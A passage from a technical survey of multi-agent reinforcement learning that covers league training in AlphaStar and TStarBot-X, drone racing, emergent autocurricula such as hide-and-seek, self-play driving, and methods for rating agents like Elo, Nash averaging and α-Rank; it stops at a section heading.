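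None of this requires an opponent, so the narrow method doesn't remedy cycling. It can make cycling worse, because step 3 relies on one ranking fitting all learners. Suppose six agents play rock, two play paper and two play scissors, and their scores come from games against one another. Paper scores best and scissors worst, so both scissors players become paper players. This leaves the population without the only move that beats paper as paper spreads.

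### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, combined both meanings of the term. They trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, usually on a new map each game. Each agent sees only the pixels on its own screen.

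For each training game, the program picks one agent at random and then three others of similar skill. If P is the estimated probability that the first agent beats agent i, then

$$\Pr(i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(P - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

If the first agent would beat another agent two thirds of the time, the other is 61% as likely to join the game as an equally skilled one. If the first would win five sixths of the time, the figure falls to 14%. The program then splits the four agents into teams at random, so agents also get used to different teammates. All the players are current learners rather than saved checkpoints, so the variety has to come from differences between the 30 agents at any given time.

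Agents that learned only from wins and losses made no progress, because a single result gives little information about thousands of actions. The game also awards points for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, and each agent has its own weight for each event. Reinforcement learning raises the agent's weighted points, while the copying method adjusts the weights to win more games. Each agent is regularly compared with another and, if it is clearly worse, copies the other's network, reward weights and hyperparameters. Most copied values then have a 5% chance of changing by 20%. According to the paper, an agent copies when its estimated win probability is below 70%. Taken literally, this rule would let the stronger of two agents copy the weaker, so it presumably means that the better agent must win at least 70% of the time. During training, the weight on picking up the flag fell, while the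 reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

Forty people with experience of such games then played with and against the agents on unfamiliar maps. On average, pairs of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. The agents had faster reactions and better aim, hitting with 80% of their shots compared with 48% for humans. Better aim doesn't fully explain their advantage, because they still won 90% of games against a team of scripted bots when their accuracy was artificially cut to 40%.

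Two professional game testers learned the agents' preferred routes on a single complex map, avoided those routes, and were winning consistently after six hours of practice. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. So the agents still had a weakness after about 450,000 training games each, but random maps made it harder to exploit.

Comparisons between versions of the agent don't isolate the effect of the population. The clearest numbers come from a side test in which two copies of an agent collect flags without opponents:

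| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points | 9 |
| Population of 30 with the same points | 14 |
| Population with evolved reward weights | 23 |
| Full agent, which adds a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

Training in the population uses different opponents and teammates from self-play, and adds copying and hyperparameter tuning. Any of these could explain the rise from 9 to 14. The test measures navigation and teamwork, so it doesn't show how easy the agents are to exploit. In the full game, self-play with standard points levelled off below the strong human players, while the full agent passed them.

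### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each with only a partial view of the other. Each player controls one of three races, which have different units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar with 12 learners, four for each race: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 started from policies trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. During training, frozen copies of the learners were added to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

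| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Play well against everyone | Find weaknesses in the current main agents | Find strategies that no league member can beat |
| Opponents | 35% latest main agents; 50% all past players, favouring the hardest; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Current main agents; while it wins under 20% of games, half its games are against their older copies | All past players, favouring the hardest |
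| Adds a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every league player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Returns to the imitation policy | Never | After adding each copy | With a 25% chance after adding each copy |

A main exploiter approximates the worst-case search in the definition of exploitability. It only has to beat the current main agents, so it can specialise in a risky attack that would fail against most other players. A main agent's training does little to encourage such an attack, because the agent has to do well against the whole mix of opponents. Its checkpoints probably won't use the attack either.

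The resets matter because learning a new strategy often means playing worse at first. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has mastered ground units. If it builds air units and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training discourages air units before the agent can learn to use them well. An exploiter that returns to the imitation policy starts with some knowledge of every unit and can develop an air attack that the main agent has never faced.

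Once a copy of the exploiter joins the league, prioritised sampling makes the main agent practise against it often. Suppose the league has 500 players, and the main agent beats 499 of them 95% of the time but the exploiter only 30% of the time. The (1 − x)² rule gives the exploiter 28% of the games. Uniform sampling would give it 0.2%, so those games would have little effect on the main agent's training.

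The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's official server. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study them over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't directly measure how exploitable the agents would be in repeated play.

Inside the league, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which the researchers take as a sign that the main agents grew more robust. But each exploiter restarted from the same policy and trained for at most 4 billion steps, while the main agents kept learning, so the remaining weaknesses may have become too hard to find within that limit. Better evidence of robustness is that the main agents beat a growing share of separate test agents, which followed particular human strategies and never joined the league. The equilibrium mixture over the league also consisted mostly of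 recent players, which suggests that training wasn't cycling through the same strategies.

### The league and the human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each component in smaller runs, with one map, one race and a limit of 10 billion steps. The rows up to 1540 have no exploiters, and from the third row on each adds something to the row above:

| Training | Elo rating of the main agent |
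|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| Plus a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1400 |
| Plus rewards for following strategies from human games | 1540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1824 |

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 84% of games against the version without them. Human data added 1,391 points, almost five times as much. The penalty alone added 380, more than the exploiters did. It is a KL penalty with a fixed reference policy, similar to the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, but the reference imitates humans instead of playing at random. AlphaStar therefore combined a league with a form of regularised self-play. The ratings don't show whether the penalty helped by damping cycles or by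 keeping human strategies in use. They also don't show what exploiters would add without human data, because every run with exploiters used all the human data.

Elo may understate the contribution of exploiters, because their purpose is to remove weaknesses rather than raise average strength. The researchers also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which rose from 6% for main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. As in the Blotto comparison, part of this rise could be automatic.

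A separate test without exploiters compared ways of choosing opponents:

| Opponents | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Half latest self, half prioritised past players | 1540 |
| Latest self only | 1519 |
| Prioritised past players only | 1273 |
| Uniformly sampled past players only | 1143 |

Naive self-play was almost as strong as the mix, but it forgot more. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46% over training, compared with about 70% for the other three methods. Most of the mix's strength seems to have come from playing the latest version of the agent, while playing older versions mainly prevented forgetting.

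### A league with less computing power

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with one race, Zerg, and far less hardware, generating games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. Their copy had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but in several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league also used few types of unit.

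Han and colleagues blame the exploiters' resets. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than 10 days per reset. With fewer steps, an exploiter that restarted from the imitation policy could hardly catch up with the main agent. Their imitation policy was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each exploiter started further behind the main agent.

The choice of race may also explain some of the missing variety. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's published games and found that its Zerg agent also relied on a small set of units against other Zerg players, so a lack of computing power may not be the full explanation.

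TStarBot-X, their final system, changed the league in three ways:

- **More directed exploiters.** Some started from imitation policies that specialised in one unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, instead of starting over.
- **Hand-written rules.** These taught the main agent a few basic responses, such as which building to make after seeing enemy air units.
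- **A moving penalty.** This kept each agent close to its own policy from about 12 hours earlier, during the first four minutes of a game. It resembles the moving reference in R-NaD.

In week-long tests, the new exploiters made the main agent stronger than it was in the copied league, but they improved the league as a whole only slightly. The rules added a little more, and the moving penalty markedly improved both the main agent and the league. As with AlphaStar, much of the gain came from regularisation and prior knowledge.

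During the full 57-day run, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. This result is less impressive because 24 of the games were against two players who specialised in other races but had to play Zerg. The agent also had no camera restriction, unlike the final AlphaStar.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* also directs the search by giving each exploiter a goal. According to the paper, these exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

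### Racing drones

A league doesn't need exploiters that keep learning. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single learner to race small drones through a course of seven gates. It drew opponents from its own checkpoints with a probability of 75%, favouring recent ones. Otherwise it drew them from 20 fixed policies:

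- Four had trained alone for speed and ignored other drones.
- Sixteen were snapshots of four agents that had trained together.

The fixed policies can't search for new weaknesses as AlphaStar's exploiters did, but they expose the learner to behaviour that its past versions may lack, such as flying straight into a crowded gate. Racing isn't zero-sum, because a collision can end the race for both drones. This league therefore deals less with rock-paper-scissors cycles than with the problem of the two drivers, where an agent learns habits that suit only its training partners.

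The four agents that trained together showed this problem. They almost never crashed into one another, but when each raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the race on average. In races between four copies of the same policy, the league policy and the policy from checkpoint training alone both completed about 90%. With more drones, the league policy completed more of the race than the checkpoint policy, but only 56% with eight.

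The researchers also ran 64,000 simulated races among policies from different training methods. The league policy completed more of the race than any other and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap. The policy trained only against checkpoints completed about 80% of the race and averaged 5.06 seconds per lap. This test favoured the league policy because the opponents included the same kinds of policy as its fixed pool, so the races between copies are better evidence that training against the extra opponents produced skills that carry over.

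The league policy then flew real drones without further training, at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. Its opponent was Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national champion:

| Race | Number of races | Average completed by the policy | Average completed by Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race. Nine races are a small sample, and the two sides had different information. A motion-capture system gave the policy the position and speed of every competitor, while Schaepper flew using the view from his drone's camera. Geles and colleagues report physical races only for the league policy, so these results show that it works outside simulation but don't show whether the league made it better than checkpoint training would have.

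### Which parts are worth their cost?

Training the drone policy took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the 20 fixed opponents. AlphaStar used 3,072 cores of specialised processors for 44 days, and TStarBot-X used 144 graphics processors for 57 days. In both leagues, much of this computation went to exploiters, which nobody intended to use as final players. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 learners were exploiters, and TStarBot-X's exploiters used two thirds of its training processors.

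A fair test of exploiters would give the same computing power to a main agent trained without them. AlphaStar's comparison may not do this, because the runs with exploiters used more computation in total if the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each learner separately. The comparison also doesn't show how much league exploiters would add on their own. They added 131 points when main exploiters were already present, but might have added more or less without them.

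Researchers can rarely afford to repeat a full run to settle such questions. Han and colleagues switched on their moving penalty after 42 days, and say that repeating the whole experiment with other settings would be too expensive. They also argue that AlphaStar should have used less computation on main exploiters, which rarely caught up with the main agents late in training. But an exploiter's failure is still some evidence that the main agent is robust, if the exploiter had enough training to find a weakness.

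The drone experiment comes closest to isolating one component, because the league and the checkpoint-only method shared their main training settings but used different pools of opponents. But the fixed pool mixed reckless solo racers with agents that had learned to fly together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Training a separate policy with each group would show whether the learner needs both.

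## What behaviour emerges when opponents set the curriculum?

An exploiter in AlphaStar's league forces the main agent to learn something new. Opponents can do this without being designed to, because whenever one learner changes its policy, the others face a different task. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call the resulting series of tasks an autocurriculum. Each step is a challenge, meaning a change in how well a policy does compared with its alternatives.

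A one-player version of Go illustrates how an opponent gives a player more to learn. The player places black stones on the board to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this puzzle into Go, which people have studied for millennia.

An autocurriculum also changes how agents explore. Normally a designer has to make an agent try actions that look worse than its current best option. Here the agent can pursue reward alone and still encounter new situations, because its opponents change.

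### Where the pressure comes from

Leibo and colleagues distinguish between pressure from rivals and pressure within a group. Herders who share a pasture, for example, each gain by grazing more animals, until the grass is gone. A rule against overgrazing helps, but each herder would rather leave enforcement to the others, so solving one problem creates the next. The argument that such problems can form a long series rests mostly on human and biological history, though Leibo and colleagues cite a simulation in which some agents learned to punish others for overusing a shared resource.

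The environment can also change. MAESTRO, a method that Samvelyan developed, chooses the opponent and the environment together. It looks for pairs with high regret, which here means an estimate of how far the learner falls short of the best possible result. Choosing the two separately can miss the hardest pair. In this invented example, the numbers are regrets:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Average |
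|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | |

Opponent A has the highest average among the opponents and map 3 has the highest among the maps, but the learner does worst against opponent B on map 3. As training went on, MAESTRO chose laser-tag maps with more walls, and racing tracks with more sharp turns.

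### Creatures that fight over a cube

Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, shows simulated animals that he evolved in 1994, some of them to compete for control of a green cube. Evolution shaped both their bodies, made of jointed blocks, and the circuits that moved them. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to get closer to it than the other. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score was

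$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

A creature that finished 1 unit from the cube while its opponent finished 3 units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by keeping its opponent away from the cube as well as by reaching it.

In most runs, two populations evolved against each other. Some creatures fell onto the cube, and others crawled, rolled or walked to it. Their opponents then evolved ways to push them away, cover the cube, or knock it aside and follow it. In some runs, the lead switched between the populations many times. When the best creatures from different runs competed, the winner batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other.

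Most creatures made the same movements whatever the opponent did, so they adapted over generations rather than during a contest. Sims judged the runs by eye, so the runs are evidence of what competition can produce, but not of how often it does. Interesting movement also doesn't require an opponent, since the same video includes creatures he selected for swimming, walking and jumping.

### Wrestlers, blockers and penalty takers

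Bansal and colleagues kept the bodies fixed and trained only the policies, by reinforcement learning. Besides sumo, their ants and humanoids raced to opposite goals, tried to get past a blocker, or took and defended penalty kicks. Agents received 1,000 points for winning and usually lost 1,000 for losing.

A humanoid that can't stand up will almost never win by chance. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents therefore also earned points for basics such as standing and moving forward, and these points gradually faded to zero. What the agents learned next went well beyond the basics:

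- Blockers raised an arm, and runners learned to duck under it.
- Sumo wrestlers took up a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads.
- In one sumo run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.
- Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball, apparently to fool the defender.

None of these behaviours earned points directly. For comparison, other agents kept receiving points for the basics throughout training. Those sumo wrestlers just stood and moved to the centre, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal in a way that opponents could easily stop. The reward for winning was therefore important, but the comparison doesn't show how much the opponents' improvement contributed, because both groups trained against learning opponents.

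### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer series of behaviours. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move these objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each game, or episode, lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. At each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents lose points for leaving the play area but get no reward for touching objects.

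| Stage | What the agents learn | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase, and hiders run away | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together into a shelter | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb a ramp and jump into the shelter | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
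| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before building | Later |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. In box surfing, a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs from the ramp onto the box and grabs it. The simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't on the ground, so the seeker can then move the box while standing on it. Real people can't do this, so the last two stages depend on an unrealistic feature of the simulator. Agents found other loopholes as well. Some hiders ran away from the play area, using boxes as shields.

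Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents mostly left the boxes alone when the reward covered the full set of observations, and moved them a lot only when the researchers restricted it to new box positions. Agents trained against opponents learned to use boxes without such a restriction, because boxes helped them compete.

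### When the series stops

An autocurriculum can stop because one side always wins, as happened to the ants that trained only against their latest opponent. In one of Sims's runs, one population also found a good strategy early, and the other never found a way to counter it.

The environment may also allow no further counter-move. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have nothing to climb with. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their game probably has no more than these six stages.

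A game may still have counter-moves left when new strategies stop appearing. Seekers took about 270 million episodes to find an answer to ramp defence, and agents trained with smaller batches of data never reached ramp defence at all. Agents also went through fewer stages in less varied environments. Without walls, games with teams of one to three agents had four stages, and one-against-one games had only two. With walls, even one-against-one games reached all six.

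A third possibility is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the same challenges recur even if the details of play differ. Bansal and colleagues saw win rates oscillate in long runs as agents adapted to changes in one opponent. The resulting policies did worse against opponents from other runs. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles because cultures preserve old solutions for a long time.

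### Growing complexity or mere change?

A new behaviour need not be more complex than the one it replaces. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some standard human move sequences and later dropped them, and AlphaZero's favourite chess openings also changed during training. Leibo and colleagues presume that the abandoned moves were worse. That is plausible for programs that kept getting stronger, but a change of openings alone doesn't show improvement, because it could also happen if training were cycling through the same strategies.

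Rewards alone don't show what behaviour has emerged. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned surf defence, which means locking the boxes so that seekers can't ride on them, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues note that ratings can show whether an agent beats its earlier versions, but not whether it does so with a new skill or a better version of an old one. Measuring how far boxes move doesn't show what the agents use them for.

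The number of stages depends partly on human judgement, since ramp defence and surf defence, for example, could count as one idea applied to different objects. The order of the stages is more informative, because it is good evidence that each side's behaviour drove the other's. Seekers have no reason to climb ramps until hiders build forts, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps until seekers climb them.

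The hide-and-seek results are weaker evidence that skills accumulate. Researchers could test this by checking whether the final agents still beat opponents from every earlier stage. They could also train new seekers directly against the final hiders. If these seekers learned just as much, the long series of opponents would have been unnecessary.

### Do the skills work outside the game?

Bansal and colleagues exposed a humanoid trained for sumo to simulated wind, which it had never experienced. At the weakest force it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. At the strongest force the averages were 123 and 95. Only the sumo humanoid had practised being pushed, so a fairer comparison would include an agent trained alone with random shoves.

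Baker and colleagues gave their agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They replaced the network's final layer and continued training, except in the counting task, where only the new layer learned. They compared the results with those of new networks and of networks trained to seek novelty:

| Task | Result of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
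| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as a new network, but slower to learn |

The last result is striking because the hiders had practised building shelters most. Tests of agents from different stages show a similar pattern. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first at returning to their starting point. But in the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never learned to use a box, did about as well as later ones. Agents from the first stage were also best at counting hidden boxes, and this ability declined in later stages.

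Baker and colleagues think the network's skills are too entangled to reuse separately. Whatever the reason, the experiment gives little evidence that the later stages taught agents a general ability to build.

### Learning to drive among copies

Driving is a more practical test. Each driver's behaviour changes the traffic that others have to handle, even though driving isn't a zero-sum game. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy in a simulator called GigaFlow, without human driving data. One neural network controls up to 150 road users at once, from lorries to pedestrians.

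A single policy can supply a varied population of opponents because each road user has its own weights for rewards and penalties, such as those for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. Road users can't see each other's weights. Some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic.

Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The drivers learned to take turns when lanes merged, to get through crowded roundabouts and to turn round when an accident blocked the road. Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. On one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. These results are much stronger evidence of transfer than hide-and-seek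 provides, although all three benchmarks are simulations.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of over 3 million kilometres between incidents. The policy drove only among copies of itself, so that figure doesn't measure how safe it would be among other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that policies trained by self-play with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves, but did worse among cars that followed hand-written rules. Training for up to 100 billion steps didn't close the gap. The paper credits GigaFlow's varied rewards with producing policies that cope better.

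However, self-play isn't always an advantage. *DriveZero* (2026) finds that it performs similarly on average to training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, even though the self-play policies received twice as many updates.

### What other drivers can't teach

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed GigaFlow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its two policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on a set of test routes where GigaFlow had scored 93. This wasn't an exact replication, because the networks were about a tenth of the size of GigaFlow's and trained on 630 and 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500.

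The failures are still informative. The researchers gave no penalty for passing a stop sign, and watched 117 recorded violations to see what the policy had learned:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the policy needed to yield to.
- In 24%, it did yield, but stopped before or after the sign.
- In 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy had mostly learned to give way to other drivers, because failing to do so can cause a crash. But ignoring a stop sign at an empty junction has no consequences, so other drivers couldn't teach it to stop there. Running a red light was penalised, but only if the policy crossed a line across its own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the policy avoided the line by driving round it in the oncoming lane. Like box surfing, this exploits how the designers built the environment.

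*SHRED* (2026) notes that GigaFlow's pedestrians move according to the same bicycle-like equations as its cars, and makes the simulated traffic more realistic by giving each type of road user its own dynamics and rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a network to drive from camera images, which real cars rely on, using a policy modelled on GigaFlow's that receives exact positions as the teacher. The network reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than one that learned from images by self-play alone.

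Self-play drivers may still fail to learn human conventions, like the two drivers who learned to keep to different sides of the road. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that they may behave in ways people can't predict, and rewards them for staying close to a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also combines self-play with human data. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that penalties for departing from recorded driving prevent self-play from exploring freely. Some limits on exploration may be worthwhile for a car that has to share the road with people.

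## How can progress be measured when there is no best agent?

Self-play has no built-in test of progress. An agent's win rate against a copy of itself stays near 50% however well it plays, and, as in the disc game, an agent can beat its previous version without improving. Researchers therefore save checkpoints, play them against one another and use the results to compute ratings. In a game with cycles, which agent looks best can depend on the rating method.

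### Why Elo misses cycles

An Elo rating assumes that one number per agent explains all its results. After each game against an agent j, agent i's rating changes as follows:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,(S - \hat p_{ij})$$

S is 1 if agent i won and 0 if it lost, p̂ is agent i's win probability as predicted by Elo's S-shaped curve, and η is a step size such as 16 or 32. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Elo therefore fits only each agent's total wins, and very different sets of results can produce the same totals.

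Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Wins per two games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 1.0 |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 1.0 |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 1.0 |

If all three agents have the same rating, Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning for each agent in every game, or one win per two games. That matches each agent's total wins, so more games won't correct the ratings, even though every pairing is one-sided.

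Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar loop in published results for Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with only a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with only a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version always beat another program, Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. The researchers then gave each agent two extra numbers and added the disc game's payoff formula to the rating difference. The new method predicted all three favourites correctly, though part of the improvement is automatic because it uses three numbers per agent instead of one.

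### How copies shift the ratings

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) points out that when a game has cycles, Elo ratings also depend on who plays whom. Adding a copy of an agent has much the same effect as scheduling more games against it. Suppose a second copy of C joins the cycle above and all pairs play equally often. B now usually beats two of its opponents, and A usually loses to two. Elo's best fit puts B 72 points above the two copies of C and A 72 points below them. These ratings give B a 70% chance of beating A, although A wins 90% of their games. As the number of copies of C grows, B's predicted chance approaches 99%.

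Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, Elo gives A about a 78% chance of beating C, but with ten copies of B, that estimate falls to 63%.

Self-play constantly produces near-copies, because neighbouring checkpoints play alike. If a run keeps one style for a long time, its many similar checkpoints raise the rating of any agent that beats that style. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this effect can also mislead population-based training that uses Elo ratings to decide which agents to copy.

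### The full table

The simplest remedy is to report the full table of results between checkpoints. Each cell depends on only two agents, so adding a copy of an agent adds a row and a column but leaves the other results unchanged. The table also shows patterns that a single rating hides. Cycling appears as diagonal bands, and forgetting appears as losses by later checkpoints to earlier ones.

The table of pairwise results takes many games to fill, and chance can produce apparent loops in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With 56 checkpoints there are 1,540 pairs and 27,720 groups of three. If all 56 were equally strong, about a quarter of those groups, nearly 7,000, would look like loops by luck alone. A researcher who finds an interesting loop should therefore replay its three pairings with new games before believing it.

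### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which condenses the table without giving copies extra weight:

1. Convert each win rate p into log-odds, a = ln(p / (1 − p)). A win rate of 90% becomes 2.2, 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −2.2.
2. Treat the log-odds as payoffs in a game where two players each pick an agent, and find the equilibrium mixture p*. If there are several, use the most evenly spread one.
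3. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture:

$$n_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, p^*_j$$

In the three-agent cycle, the mixture gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three ratings are 0. Adding a second copy of C splits C's weight between the two copies and leaves every rating at 0. Adding a weak agent that loses to everyone doesn't change the other ratings either, because the mixture gives it no weight. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture contains only that agent, and the others' ratings are their log-odds against it.

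The best rating is always 0, whether the agents are beginners or masters, so ratings alone can't show progress. Looking at which checkpoints the mixture contains is more useful. If training is working, the mixture's weight should move to recent checkpoints, as it did in AlphaStar's league. A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the user has to cap it.

Nash averaging can rate agents on tasks as well as against one another, but then it may base the ratings on only a few tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* criticises this and the method's sensitivity to which agents are in the data. It proposes voting methods instead, including one that uses only the number of tasks or games in which one agent does better than another. Like Nash clustering, that method finds the winners, removes them and repeats.

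Nash averaging is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends Nash averaging's protection against copies to games with any number of players and any payoffs. The method rates each strategy by how much a player would gain or lose on average by switching to it from a particularly stable coarse correlated equilibrium.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rate agents by how long they would survive in a simple model of evolution. In a symmetric two-player game, everyone in a population of m players starts with the same agent. Now and then one player switches to a different agent at random. The newcomer then either takes over the whole population or disappears. If Δ is the newcomer's payoff against the resident minus the resident's payoff against the newcomer, the chance of a takeover is

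$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

and 1/m if Δ is zero. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends with it in the long run.

The parameter α controls how much payoffs matter. With m = 50, α = 10 and win rates as payoffs, a newcomer that wins 90% of its games against the resident almost always takes over, and one that loses 90% almost never does. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. At that point the ranking depends only on which agent wins each matchup, not by how much. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs, for example, α-Rank gives each move a score of one third, although the equilibrium mixture is (1/16, 5/8, 5/16).

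Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number therefore doesn't affect the ranking when α is large, but adding a copy of an agent does. With a second copy of C in the three-agent cycle, the population leaves A twice as fast, because either copy can replace A. The scores become 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for each copy of C, so B looks best, just as it does with Elo.

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to 56 checkpoints from an AlphaZero chess run. The last checkpoint came first with a score of 0.39, but one from 86% of the way through training ranked fifth, above several later ones. When they repeated the ranking at successive points in training, some older checkpoints lost their place among the top agents and later regained it. Nash averaging showed the same pattern. The pattern could reflect real cycles, but it could also come from chance in close results.

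### Small changes, large jumps

Both methods can change abruptly when two agents are almost equal. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 82% of the time. The table shows what happens when A's win rate against C rises from 49% to 51%, with α very large:

| | Nash average at 49% | Nash average at 51% | α-Rank score at 49% | α-Rank score at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −1.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
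| C | 0 | −0.04 | 0.33 | 0 |

At 49% there is a cycle, so both methods rate the three agents equally. At 51%, A beats both of the others. With 100 games per pair, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 percentage points, so luck could easily decide between the two rankings. Elo is much steadier here, since A's rating would rise by only about 5 points.

A smaller α softens the jump, but the scores then depend on the choice of α. With α = 10, A's score is 0.73 at 49% and almost 1 at 51%. Nash averaging's equilibrium mixture is more dependable than its ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if the log-odds are slightly wrong, the mixture still does almost as well as it should against every agent in the table. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) finds that noise in match results strongly affects α-Rank and offers ways to choose the most informative pairings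 to replay.

### When exact exploitability is possible

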